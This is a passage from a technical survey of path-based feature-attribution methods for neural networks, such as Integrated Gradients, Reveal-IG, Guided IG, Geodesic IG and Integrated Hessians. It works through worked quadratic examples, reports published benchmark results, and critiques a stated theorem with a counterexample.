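(IG score from μ) + ½·Hᵢᵢ·σ² − ½·(HC)ᵢᵢ.

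The two corrections have opposite signs. They cancel if the baselines are independent and have the same variance as the input noise, leaving IG from the mean baseline. A definition of Expected Gradients is therefore incomplete if it doesn't state the noise setting.

*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) tested such a combination on seven image networks, with eight noisy copies and six baselines. When all the baselines had equal weight, it did worse than SmoothGrad on one of the two measures for four of the seven networks. When better-performing baselines had more weight, it beat SmoothGrad on both measures for all seven. In this test, the choice of baselines mattered more than the noise.

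### Baselines on the original line

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* restricts the random baselines to the original line, which amounts to giving late gradients more weight than early ones. With uniform sampling, the gradient at time t gets weight t, and for a quadratic the score is

dᵢ·(½·∂f/∂xᵢ(b) + ⅓·(Hd)ᵢ),

where d = x − b and (Hd)ᵢ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·dⱼ. IG has 1 and ½ in place of ½ and ⅓.

The formula reproduces the score of ⅓ for each feature of the signed product. The scores for x1 in the selector and for both features of the squared difference stay at zero whatever the weights. Reweighting can also produce zeros where IG gives nonzero scores. For x1·x2 at (1,1) with a baseline of (−2,−2), IG gives each feature −1.5, while Path-Sampled IG gives each feature zero.

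The paper argues that the method makes scores more stable. It models the gradients along the line as a signal plus uncorrelated noise and proves that uniform sampling cuts the variance of each score to one third. In 1,000 simulated trials on x1 + x2 + x3, the variance fell from 0.00992 to 0.00333. But the weights also shrink the signal. In a linear model, every score falls to half its IG value while the standard deviation falls only to 1/√3, or 58%, so the noise relative to the score is about 15% larger than with IG. For functions whose gradients are concentrated near the input, the weights shrink the signal less and the method compares more favourably with IG.

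### Reveal-IG

Murphy and Shrestha extend the averaging with Reveal-IG, the method that weakened the shadow in the moving-bump test. Its path runs through probability distributions over inputs rather than single inputs, from a broad distribution that contains little information about the input being explained to a narrow one centred on it. At each stage, the method computes the model's average output over the current distribution and credits each feature with the changes in that average that come from changing the feature's own distribution.

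For images, each normalised pixel value has an independent normal distribution. The mean moves from 0 to the pixel's actual value, while the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.25. A feature's score has one part from the change in mean and another from the change in standard deviation.

For a quadratic, the average output depends only on the means and the variances:

f(μ) + ½·Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ·σᵢ².

If the means move in a straight line from 0 to x, the first part of the score is IG from zero. The second is half of Hᵢᵢ times the change in feature i's variance. With a start variance of 1 and an end variance of s², the score is

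IGᵢ − ½·Hᵢᵢ·(1 − s²).

As s shrinks to zero, this becomes the Expected Gradients score for independent baselines with mean 0 and variance 1. At s = 0.25, each feature of the squared difference scores −0.94. The signed product's features score ½ each, but only because the means start at zero. If the means started at (−1, −1), both features would score 0. The selector's x1 scores zero. Because the features vary independently, interactions affect the scores only through the path of the means, as in IG. Murphy and Shrestha list this independence as a limitation because it ignores correlations between pixels or features.

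#### Results on images

Murphy and Shrestha tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They compared it with seven other methods, including IG, Expected Gradients and SmoothGrad on raw gradients. Higher is better on all the measures below. The first two measures are the insertion test's result minus the deletion test's, with pixels ranked by their positive scores in the first and by the absolute value of their scores in the second. The object measure is the share of positive scores that falls on the photographed object. Sensitivity-n is the correlation between the total score of a random set of pixels and the change in output when those pixels are removed.

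| Measure | Network | IG | Expected Gradients | SmoothGrad | Best of all seven | Reveal-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scores | ResNet-50 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 0.020 | 0.104 | 0.234 |
| Positive scores | ViT-B/16 | 0.209 | 0.198 | 0.053 | 0.269 | 0.495 |
| Size of scores | ResNet-50 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Size of scores | ViT-B/16 | 0.164 | 0.149 | 0.326 | 0.366 | 0.377 |
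| Share on object | ResNet-50 | 0.518 | 0.505 | 0.567 | 0.614 | 0.596 |
| Share on object | ViT-B/16 | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.528 | 0.536 | 0.555 |
| Sensitivity-n | ResNet-50 | 0.020 | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Sensitivity-n | ViT-B/16 | 0.023 | 0.014 | −0.006 | 0.034 | 0.081 |

Reveal-IG's lead is largest on measures that use the sign of the scores, and it nearly disappears on measures that use only their size. SmoothGrad's rankings by size are good, but its signs are close to useless. Reveal-IG's correlation of 0.08 is more than double the best rival's, but it is still weak, so its scores predict little about the effect of removing a given set of pixels.

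Much of the advantage depends on stopping at a noisy version of the photograph. When Murphy and Shrestha reduced the final standard deviation from 0.25 to 1/256, the ResNet-50 result for positive scores fell from 0.234 to 0.124, which removes about 70% of the gain over IG. Sensitivity-n fell from 0.080 to 0.035, roughly the same as the best competing method. The scores at 0.25 explain the average output over noisy copies of the photograph, so part of the improvement comes from explaining a smoother quantity. The method is also slower, taking about 1.1 seconds per photograph on ResNet-50 compared with 0.165 for IG.

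#### Results on tables of data

For tabular data, each feature's distribution starts as the spread of values in the training set and narrows towards the input's value. Murphy and Shrestha trained small neural networks to predict bicycle rentals, California house prices and wine quality, and evaluated 1,000 predictions from each.

One test reveals features from the highest score to the lowest, then in the reverse order, and measures the gap between the two sets of outputs. A larger gap is better. The other test measures instability, which is the largest change in the scores when the input changes very slightly, so lower values are better. KernelSHAP, included for comparison, estimates Shapley values by replacing features with values from the data.

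| Measure | Dataset | IG | Expected Gradients | KernelSHAP | Reveal-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered reveal | Bicycles | 0.819 | 0.636 | 1.010 | 0.973 |
| Ordered reveal | Houses | 2.229 | 2.125 | 2.348 | 2.183 |
| Ordered reveal | Wine | 1.371 | 1.116 | 1.505 | 1.438 |
| Instability | Bicycles | 6.4 | 38.4 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Instability | Houses | 13.9 | 28.1 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Instability | Wine | 5.5 | 18.8 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

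KernelSHAP wins the ordered test on all three datasets, and Reveal-IG falls slightly behind plain IG on house prices. Murphy and Shrestha note that methods based on replacing features have an advantage in tests that replace features. Reveal-IG is the most stable of the four methods. Expected Gradients is by far the least stable, perhaps because each explanation averages only 64 random draws, which adds sampling noise. Reveal-IG is much slower here, taking about 1.5 seconds per prediction, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for IG or KernelSHAP.

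The interactions in these datasets are unknown, so the results cannot show whether Reveal-IG finds features whose contributions cancel in IG. The quadratic case suggests that it finds them only when the change of starting point or the feature's own curvature happens to help.

### The three examples side by side

The table gives exact expected scores at the inputs used throughout. The input noise has variance σ² and is independent across features. For Expected Gradients, the baseline values are −1 or 1 with equal probability for the squared difference and the signed product, and 0 or 1 for the selector. Reveal-IG starts with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1.

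| Procedure | Squared difference, each feature | Signed product, each feature | Selector, x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise between fixed endpoints | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradients averaged around the line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | σ² | 0 | 0 |
| Expected Gradients, independent baseline values | −1 | ½ | 0 |
| Expected Gradients, perfectly correlated baseline values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
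| Path-Sampled IG, uniform sampling | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |
| Reveal-IG, final standard deviation 0.25 | −0.94 | ½ | 0 |

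## Fitting the path to the model

The proof that every linear rule gives some misleading zeros covers any fixed path, because the method integrates f, g and f + g along the same path. The proof does not apply to a method that chooses its path from the model's gradients, because that method may use a different path for each function, so its scores for f + g need not be the sum of its scores for f and g.

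Methods that fit the path to the model still satisfy completeness and dummy, because these hold on any path. They do not satisfy linearity, so we can no longer score a polynomial term by term, and a tiny new term can change the credit for all the others. Without linearity, these methods also fall outside the averages of monotone path methods that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn characterize.

### Guided IG

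An early method of this kind is Guided IG, which Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, designed to remove speckle from heatmaps. They traced some of the speckle to steep gradients on irrelevant pixels along the straight line. Their algorithm builds the path step by step:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that have not reached their input values, select those with the smallest partial derivatives in absolute value. For images, this is the lowest 10%.
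3. Move only these features towards their input values and record their contributions.
4. Repeat from the new point until every feature has arrived.

An optional set of anchors forces the path to return to the straight line at regular intervals.

The adaptive path can give a feature a score of zero when the straight line does not. For x1·x2 at (1,1) from (0,0), the two partial derivatives stay equal, so both features move together and score ½ each. Adding 0.01·x1 to the function changes the derivative for x1 to x2 + 0.01, while the derivative for x2 is still x1. At the start x2 has the smaller derivative, so it moves first, all the way to 1, and adds nothing because x1 is still 0. Then x1 moves and is credited with the whole change in output. The scores are (1.01, 0), compared with (0.51, 0.5) from IG.

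Small changes in the input can have the same effect. For the selector with a baseline of zero, Guided IG gives (0, 0.99, 0) at the input (1, 0.99, 1) and about (½, 0, ½) at (1, 1.01, 1). Features x1 and x2 begin with equal derivatives, and whichever gets slightly ahead then moves all the way. Myana, Jha and Wu point out in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) that Guided IG's scores are discontinuous in the input for similar reasons.

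Guided IG greedily approximates a path that minimizes the sum of the absolute contributions of all features at all points. That sum is at least the total rise and fall of the output along the path. On the straight line it is 0 for the squared difference, 1 for the selector and 2 for the signed product, and no other path has a smaller sum. For the signed product, every path must cross a point where one feature is zero, so the output has to fall from 1 to 0 and rise back to 1. Leaving the straight lines on which IG gives these zeros therefore would not improve Guided IG's objective. For the squared difference, Guided IG never leaves the line, because the two derivatives always have the same size.

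Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the scores with human outlines of the objects in ImageNet photographs, using a measure where higher is better. Guided IG raised the result from 0.629 to 0.705 on one network and from 0.669 to 0.711 on another. On retina scans, Guided IG lowered the result from 0.833 to 0.619 without anchors, but raised it to 0.863 with 20 anchors.

The Guided IG paper also scores closed paths, which start and end at the same image, and argues that every feature should score zero on them. Guided IG's mean squared error was about four to five times smaller than IG's. But this test counts real interactions as errors. For the noise-free function x1·x2, IG around the triangle from (0,0) to (1,0) to (1,1) and back gives (−½, ½), and both scores equal the triangle's area in magnitude.

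### IG²

Zhuo and Ge build their path in the other direction, from the input outwards:

1. Choose a reference example from another class.
2. Measure the squared distance between the network's internal representations of the current point and the reference, usually in its second-to-last layer.
3. Take a step of fixed size in the direction that reduces this distance fastest, and repeat for a set number of steps.
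4. Use the end point as the baseline, and integrate the output's gradient along the path.

For max(x1, x2 − 1) at (3,3), with (0,0) as the reference and the output itself as the representation, the path first lowers x1 to 2, then follows the crease (where x1 = x2 − 1) down to (0,1). The function has no partial derivatives on the crease, but if we round the crease off slightly, both features fall at the same rate along it and the scores are about (2, 1). These happen to equal the baseline Shapley values from (0,0), although the path's baseline is (0,1).

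When the representation is the output, each feature moves in proportion to its own partial derivative. Its contribution at each step is therefore the square of that derivative times a factor that all the features share, so contributions cannot have opposite signs. For the selector, following the gradient from (1,1,1) until the output reaches 0 gives scores of (0.15, 0.84, 0.01). x1 now gets some credit, but the path ends at (1.27, 0.23, 1.06), where x1 has gone past the value that fully selects x2. If the path always follows the gradient, we cannot also choose the baseline where it ends.

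The method does not help with the other two examples. In both, the model's output at the input equals its output at the original baseline, so the path never leaves the input when that baseline is the reference.

Tests of IG² on images have had mixed results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with IG, scoring each method by its insertion result minus its deletion result. With all three networks, IG² beat IG on ImageNet but lost to it on photographs of flowers. In the worst case, IG² scored 0.019 and IG scored 0.177.

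### Geodesic IG

A geodesic is a shortest path under some measure of length. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, a paper they have since revised, take the measure from the model's gradient. They define the matrix G = ∇f·∇fᵀ at each point, and a small step δ then has squared length

δᵀGδ = (∇f·δ)².

The length of a small step is the absolute change in output that it causes. The length of a whole path is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along it:

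L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |d/dt f(γ(t))| dt.

Every path has a length of at least |f(x) − f(b)|, and any path on which the output never reverses direction has exactly that length. In the max example, this includes every path on which both features only rise, with scores anywhere from (3, 0) to (1, 2). In the selector, the straight line gives (0, ½, ½) and the path that moves x2, then x1, then x3 gives (1, 0, 0). Both have length 1, so the metric does not determine whether x1 scores zero.

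Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique in flat regions. They can also be non-unique where the gradient is steep, because with two or more features a path can move along a contour of constant output without adding to its length.

#### Two approximations

For small models, they search a network of sampled points:

1. Sample points and link each one to its k nearest neighbours.
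2. Give each link a cost equal to its ordinary length times the average size of the gradient along it.
3. Find the cheapest route from baseline to input with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths.
4. Integrate the gradient along the route. Completeness requires multiplying by each feature's movement on each link, although the printed formula uses the feature's total displacement.

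Unlike the length defined by G, the penalty in the second step applies to all movement through steep regions, including movement along a contour. This makes the computed paths avoid steep regions, which the metric G alone would not do.

Large models need too many sampled points, so for them the method starts from the straight line and shifts its points to lower an energy. The energy combines the distance from the original line with β times the size of the gradient. The printed formula subtracts the gradient term, which would attract the path to steep regions, but the accompanying description implies a plus sign. An optimizer learns a normal distribution for each point's shift, and an extra penalty keeps the ends of the path near the baseline and the input. Salek and Enguehard state that minimizing this energy is not the same as finding a geodesic.

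Neither approximation removes the zeros in the two-feature examples. In the squared difference, the gradient is zero on the diagonal, so the straight line has a gradient-weighted length of zero. In the signed product, the size of the gradient equals the distance from the origin, and the path with the smallest weighted length goes straight through the origin. In the max example, the gradient has size 1 on both sides of the crease, so the straight line again has the smallest weighted length and x2 still scores 0. With a finite sample of points, the first method would follow these lines only roughly.

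### The No-Cancellation Completeness axiom

Salek and Enguehard propose a new axiom, which an earlier version of their paper called Strong Completeness:

Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |f(x) − f(b)|,

where Aᵢ is the score of feature i. The absolute scores must add up to the absolute change in output. Their motivation is a classifier that gives nearly the same output to a whole group of points, while IG gives some of those points a large positive score for one feature and a large negative score for the other. The squared difference shows the same pattern just off the diagonal.

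If a method satisfies completeness, the new axiom holds exactly when no two scores have opposite signs. The axiom therefore rules out cancellation between features when their scores are added up, but it still allows contributions to cancel within one feature's score. For example, the selector's scores of (0, ½, ½) satisfy the axiom even though x1's two interactions have cancelled.

The squared difference has the same value at (0,0) and (1,1), so the axiom requires the absolute scores to add up to zero, which means both features must score zero. The same is true of the signed product. The axiom therefore gives the same zeros that make IG appear to miss these interactions, and it rules out the one-at-a-time scores of (1, −1), which would reveal one of them.

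### A linear function contradicts the theorem

Salek and Enguehard state a theorem that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic under G. They assume that the function is continuously differentiable, that its gradient vanishes only at isolated points along the path, if at all, that a geodesic exists, and that each feature's contribution varies continuously along the path.

For f = x1 − x2, with baseline (0,0) and input (2,1), the partial derivatives are 1 and −1 everywhere, so every path gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of −1. The absolute scores add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1. All the conditions hold, since the gradient is never zero and the straight line is a geodesic. The line is a geodesic because the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 along it, which gives the minimum length of 1.

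The proof excludes this case by assuming that a geodesic's velocity is always parallel to the gradient, but the theorem does not include this assumption. If it were true, each contribution would be a squared partial derivative times a shared factor, as in IG² with the output as its representation, and all the scores would have the same sign. For x1 − x2, however, a path that follows the gradient from (0,0) reaches only points of the form (s, −s), so it cannot reach (2,1).

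The claim does not follow from the metric. The proof cites the geodesic equation, which requires the inverse of G, but G has no inverse when there are two or more features. Salek and Enguehard suggest adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to G to make it invertible, and expect the theorem to hold approximately. For x1 − x2, the modified metric is the same at every point, so its geodesics are straight lines and the scores remain 2 and −1, however small the multiple is.

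Half of the theorem would hold if a geodesic were defined as a path that follows the gradient without reversing, but most inputs would then have no geodesic. Unless the gradient at the baseline is zero, all such paths from the baseline lie on a single curve.

A path can also satisfy the axiom without being the shortest. For f = x1, a path from 0 to 2 and back to 1 has length 3, while the shortest path has length 1, but it still gives x1 a score of 1, which satisfies the axiom. The proof excludes such paths by assuming that if a feature's total is positive or negative, its contributions never change sign along the path.

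No path method can satisfy the axiom for every function, because x1 − x2 gets the same scores, (2, −1), on every path. Any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy must also give these scores. They seem right for a model in which one feature raises the output and the other lowers it, so the example counts against the axiom as well as the theorem.

### Half-moons and photographs

Salek and Enguehard first tested the method on half-moons, a standard set of points that form two interlocking crescents. They generated 10,000 points, trained a small network to tell the crescents apart, and used (−0.5, −0.5) as the baseline. For each method, they ranked the points by the sum of their absolute scores and measured what share of the top half the network assigned to the upper crescent. They repeated this with noise levels from 0.05 to 0.65 and took the area under the curve of share against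 noise. This area cannot exceed 0.6 and is about 0.3 for random scores.

The second test used a ConvNext network, a black baseline and 100 photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, a set of labelled images. The test masked the pixels with the largest absolute scores and recorded the fall in the predicted class's probability and in its log-odds. Higher values are better in all columns except time.

| Method | Half-moons | Fall in probability | Fall in log-odds | Seconds per photograph |
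|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.299 | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |
| Input times gradient | 0.328 | 0.21 | 1.28 | under 1 |
| IG | 0.487 | 0.21 | 1.25 | about 1 |
| Guided IG | 0.361 | 0.20 | 1.18 | about 5 |
| Occlusion | 0.520 | 0.19 | 1.16 | about 30 |
| Geodesic IG, nearest neighbours | 0.531 | – | – | – |
| Geodesic IG, energy | 0.504 | 0.27 | 1.44 | about 840 |

Geodesic IG comes first in both tests, but on half-moons it only narrowly beats occlusion, which covers up features and records the change in output. The design of that test also favours the new axiom. If a method's absolute scores add up to the change in output, its ranking of the points follows the network's predictions. A method that gave the entire change to the vertical coordinate at every point would do as well as any other, so the test provides little evidence about how the credit should be divided.

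The photographs are better evidence that the method finds influential pixels. The fall in probability is 29% larger than with the next-best methods. But the sample is small, the results have no confidence intervals, and the computation took about 23 hours on one graphics processor. Masking by absolute score also ignores signs, so the test cannot show whether the method handles cancellation correctly.

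### Reweighting the output instead

Two methods from 2026 modify IG without fitting the path to the model. Spectral IG, from Kim and colleagues, treats the difference between an image and its baseline as a matrix and splits it into components by singular value decomposition. It introduces the largest components first, so coarse shapes appear before fine texture. Because the path depends only on the image and the baseline, the method is still linear in the model, and the proof about linear rules applies to it. If we write the features of the small examples as a single row, there is only one component, so the path is the same straight line that IG uses and the zeros remain. Spectral IG is designed to reduce noise, and on ImageNet with one network it scored 0.342 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.159 for IG.

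Entropy-Regularized IG, from Myana and colleagues, normally keeps the straight line and changes how each step's output is shared out. With gᵢ as the partial derivative for feature i, the score is

∫ wᵢ df, where wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so completeness holds. A larger τ makes them more equal. The method is not linear in the model because the weights depend on the gradient. A feature's contributions now cancel only if the output rises and falls along the path.

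The squared difference and the signed product still give (0, 0). The selector's x1 gets about 0.31 with τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues recommend, but this does not mean that the method has detected its role, because a weight is positive even when the partial derivative is zero. If we add a fourth feature that the function ignores, both it and x1 score about 0.24. The ignored feature's nonzero score violates the dummy axiom.

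For x1 − x2 at (2,1), the two squared derivatives are equal, so each feature scores ½. These scores satisfy No-Cancellation Completeness, but x2's score is positive even though x2 lowers the output.

Myana and colleagues also tested a variant that multiplies each weight by the sign of the partial derivative, so that opposing contributions can cancel again. Across six image networks, the overlap between high-scoring pixels and the photographed object rose from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25. But insertion results fell on all six, from 0.693 to 0.412 on one, and the scores became less stable. Their explanation is that gradients change sign along the path more often on the background than on the object, so cancellation removes background pixels from the heatmap, including some that affect the output.

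## Reporting interactions separately from single-feature scores

The methods so far all give each feature one number, which combines any opposing effects before a reader sees them. Another approach gives each pair of features its own score, so effects that sum to zero can appear as two opposing entries in a table.

### Integrated gradients applied twice

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) introduced a table of this kind in *Explaining Explanations*. They called it Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. With the baseline fixed, a feature's IG score is a function of the input, so we can apply IG to the score just as we apply it to the output. The entry Γᵢⱼ is the part of feature i's score that IG attributes to feature j.

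Write d = x − b for the displacement. At the point b + β·d, a fraction β of the way to the input, feature i's IG score is

β·dᵢ·∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + αβ·d) dα.

To apply IG again, we need the derivative of this score with respect to xⱼ. If the end of the inner line moves slightly, a point a fraction α of the way along it moves α times as far, so the chain rule adds a factor of α. Multiplying by dⱼ and integrating over β gives, for two different features,

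Γᵢⱼ = dᵢ·dⱼ·∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ·∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(b + αβ·d) dα dβ.

When j = i, the score also changes through the displacement dᵢ in front of the integral, which adds the first-order term dᵢ·∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + αβ·d) dα dβ.

IG satisfies completeness, so each row of the table adds up to that feature's IG score, and the whole table adds up to the change in output. The table is also symmetric for smooth functions, because the order of differentiation does not matter.

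The second derivatives of a quadratic are constants, and the double integral of αβ is ¼. Each off-diagonal entry is therefore a quarter of the interaction, and the diagonal entry is the feature's own linear and squared terms plus a quarter of each of its interactions. For the squared difference at (1,1), the table is

| | x1 | x2 | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | ½ | −½ | 0 |
| x2 | −½ | ½ | 0 |

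The signed product's rows are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). In the selector, x1's row is (0, ¼, −¼), which shows that x1 interacts positively with x2 and negatively with x3. A constant function's table contains only zeros, so the table distinguishes a constant function from all three examples.

Janizek and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that computes "exclusive or", which is high when exactly one of two binary features is on. For features that are 0 or 1, this is the same function as the squared difference. With a zero baseline, IG gives both features a score of zero at both (0,0) and (1,1). Integrated Hessians gives all zeros at (0,0), but at (1,1) it gives 5.48 for the diagonal entries and −5.48 for the off-diagonal ones. Computing the Hessian only at the input would not have shown the interaction, because the network's output is flat around all four possible inputs.

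Integrated Hessians does not help when the path from baseline to input misses a region. The product αβ specifies a position on the straight line between them, so the method evaluates second derivatives only on that line. For max(x1, x2 − 1) at (3,3), the table contains 3 for x1 with itself and zeros everywhere else.

### Interactions that land on the diagonal

For x1·x2 at (1,1) with a baseline of zero, neither feature has an effect of its own, since the product is zero whenever either feature is. Yet all four entries of the Integrated Hessians matrix are ¼, including the diagonal entries, which Janizek and colleagues read as each feature's main effect with its interactions subtracted. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object to the method for this reason in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023).

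The misplaced part can also cancel a real main effect. For x1 − 4·x1·x2 at (1,1), x1's diagonal entry is 1 − 1 = 0, although raising x1 alone from the baseline raises the output by 1. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) found a similar problem in a small transformer that adds integers. Integrated Hessians gave a minus sign a score of its own, although the sign should have no effect until a number follows it.

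For a quadratic, we can separate a feature's own effect from its interactions. Subtracting the other entries in a row from the diagonal entry gives the feature's own effect, and multiplying an off-diagonal entry by four gives the full interaction. For the squared difference, each feature's own effect is ½ + ½ = 1 and the interaction is 4·(−½) = −2. Functions with higher powers need a different decomposition.

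### Decomposition by groups of features

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn split the function into parts they call synergy functions, one for each group of features. Each synergy function depends only on the features in its group and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value.

We can calculate the parts by starting with single features and working up to larger groups. A single feature's part is the change in output when only that feature moves from the baseline. A pair's part is the change when both features move, minus their single parts. This equals the difference between a feature's two one-at-a-time scores. Larger groups follow the same pattern. The squared difference has parts of +1 for x1, +1 for x2 and −2 for the pair. The selector has parts of +1 for x3 alone, +1 for x1 with x2 and −1 for x1 with x3.

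Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the decomposition is unique under four conditions. The parts must add up to the change in output. The part for any group that contains an irrelevant feature must be zero. Adding a function whose part for a group is zero must not change that group's part. A group's part must also be zero if the output stays constant whenever all features outside the group are at their baseline values.

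Under the last condition, a feature at its baseline value counts as absent, so the signs of the parts depend on which end of the path we treat as absence. Measured from its usual baseline, the signed product has parts of −2, −2 and +4. If we measure each feature's effect with the other at its input value, the parts are +2, +2 and −4.

The decomposition can detect effects in some regions that the straight line misses. For max(x1, x2 − 1) at (3,3), it assigns 3 to x1, 2 to x2 and −2 to the pair. But like the one-at-a-time scores, these parts depend only on the function's values at the corners of the box. For x1²·x2 − x1·x2 at (1,1), they are all zero, whereas Integrated Hessians gives 7/36 for x1's own term and −1/36 for its interaction with x2. The number of groups also doubles with each new feature and passes a million at 20 features.

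Baniecki and colleagues propose a table that keeps main effects out of the off-diagonal entries without listing every group of features. Their method, Meta-IG, first sets feature i to its input value and all the others to the baseline. Feature i's IG score at this point is its diagonal entry. The method then moves the other features to their input values one at a time, records how i's score changes at each step, and averages the changes over all orders.

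| Example | Integrated Hessians, x1's row | Groups containing x1 | Meta-IG, x1's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | ½, −½ | x1: 1; pair: −2 | 1, −1 |
| Signed product | −1, 1 | x1: −2; pair: 4 | −2, 2 |
| Selector | 0, ¼, −¼ | with x2: 1; with x3: −1 | 0, ½, −½ |

The Meta-IG rows still add up to the IG scores, but the table need not be symmetric. For x1 + x1·x2², x2 contributes a third of the interaction to x1's score, while x1 contributes two thirds of it to x2's score.

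### How IG and Shapley divide each group's part

A single-feature score has to divide these parts among the features. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe fourteen methods as different rules for doing so. They expand the function around the baseline and group the terms by the features they contain. For example, the terms in x1·x2, x1²·x2 and x1·x2² belong to the pair x1 and x2, and all such terms add up to the pair's part in the decomposition above.

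Their example is a scene classifier whose score for "study room" is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each feature is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. When all three are present, the book's Shapley value is its own 3 plus a third of the interaction's 2, or about 3.67. Occlusion, which removes one object and measures the change in the score, gives the book its own 3 plus the full 2, or 5.

Deng and colleagues call a rule fair if it gives each feature all of its own effect and divides each interaction's effect only among the features involved, with nothing left over or counted twice. IG and the Shapley value meet this standard, but both give x1 a score of zero in the squared difference, because x1 receives its own +1 and half of the interaction's −2. Occlusion gives each feature −1, but only because it counts the interaction twice, once for each feature.

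With a baseline of zero, IG divides a product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents. If feature i has exponent mᵢ, then xᵢ times the term's partial derivative for that feature equals mᵢ times the term. At a fraction t of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the partial derivative is t^(M−1) times its value at the input, where M is the sum of the exponents. Integrating t^(M−1) from 0 to 1 gives 1/M, so feature i gets a share of mᵢ/M. For example, x1 gets two thirds of x1²·x2. For x1·x2·x3², IG's shares are ¼, ¼ and ½, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third.

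Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive IG from a rule that gives feature i a share mᵢ/M of a product of powers, where mᵢ is the feature's exponent and M is the sum of all the exponents. Integrated Hessians applies this rule twice, so Γᵢⱼ gets a share of mᵢ·mⱼ/M². For x1·x2·x3, each of the nine entries gets one ninth of the product.

### When pair scores cancel

For the function x1·x2 − (9/4)·x1·x2·x3 at (1,1,1), with a baseline of zero, the entry for x1 and x2 is zero because the first term contributes ¼ and the second contributes −(9/4)·(1/9) = −¼. The two features still interact at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. Their mixed second derivative is 1 − (9/4)·x3, which is positive when x3 is below 4/9 and negative when it is above.

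Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe two alternatives to Integrated Hessians. The augmented version gives each single feature and each pair its exact part, and uses the Integrated Hessians rule only to divide interactions of three or more features. Sum of Powers divides those larger interactions among pairs alone. Cancellation can still occur in both methods. For x1·x2 − c·x1·x2·x3, the augmented version gives the pair x1 and x2 a score of zero when c is 4.5, and Sum of Powers does so when c is 3. Every linear method that scores only single features and pairs has such a function, for the same reason that every linear rule for single features gives some misleading zeros.

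Pair scores also cannot always distinguish a three-way interaction from several two-way ones. At (1,1,1), all nine entries in the Integrated Hessians table are ⅓ for both 3·x1·x2·x3 and (4/3)·(x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3) − (1/3)·(x1 + x2 + x3).

Butler and colleagues extend the method by applying IG a third time. In the cancelling example, the zero for x1 and x2 then separates into 1/24, 1/24 and −1/12, where the negative entry belongs to all three features together. They tested the extension on 500 noisy examples of 3·x1·x2·x3 + x4 + x5 + x5·x6 + x6·x7·x8. After fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model, they recovered the expected structure from both the second-order and third-order scores. The drawbacks are that the table has n³ entries for n features and that the third-order scores can cancel against fourth-order terms.

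### Networks without second derivatives

In a network of rectified linear units, as in max(x1, x2 − 1), all the interactions lie on the creases, where one linear piece meets another. The second derivatives do not exist on the creases and are zero everywhere else, and a program that samples points along the line will almost never land on a crease.

The single unit max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 at (1,1), and with a baseline of zero, each feature has an IG score of ½. The line from the baseline to the input crosses the unit's crease halfway. A program that ignores the crease gets off-diagonal entries of zero and diagonal entries of about 0.15. These add up to 0.31 instead of 1, so a completeness check would reveal the error. If we round off the crease and make the rounding ever sharper, the entries approach 0.33 on the diagonal and 0.17 off it, which add up to 1.

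Janizek and colleagues smooth the creases by replacing each unit with SoftPlus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), which approaches the original unit as β grows. The network doesn't need retraining. With β = 10, the bend in the example covers about a sixth of the line, and with β = 100 less than a fiftieth, so a larger β needs more sample points. For a network with one layer, they prove that the number needed grows at most with the square of β. They usually needed far fewer than 300 points. A small β needs fewer points, but the scores then explain a smoother network than the original.

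### Tests on simulated interactions

To test whether Integrated Hessians finds the right pairs, Janizek and colleagues generated data with known interactions. They drew ten features independently from a normal distribution and chose 20 of the 45 possible pairs. They applied the same function to each chosen pair, and the label was a weighted sum of the results, with random weights that added up to 1. They ran the experiment with five functions: tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), cos(xᵢ + xⱼ), the product, the maximum and the minimum.

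The researchers trained a network with three layers of 64 rectified linear units, which explained over 99% of the variance in the labels. They used each method to rank the interactions for every example. They then multiplied the highest-ranked terms in the labels by random noise, retrained the network five times at each stage, and measured the error. With a good ranking, the noise corrupts the largest terms first, so the error rises quickly. They altered the labels instead of removing features because removing two features also removes their main effects.

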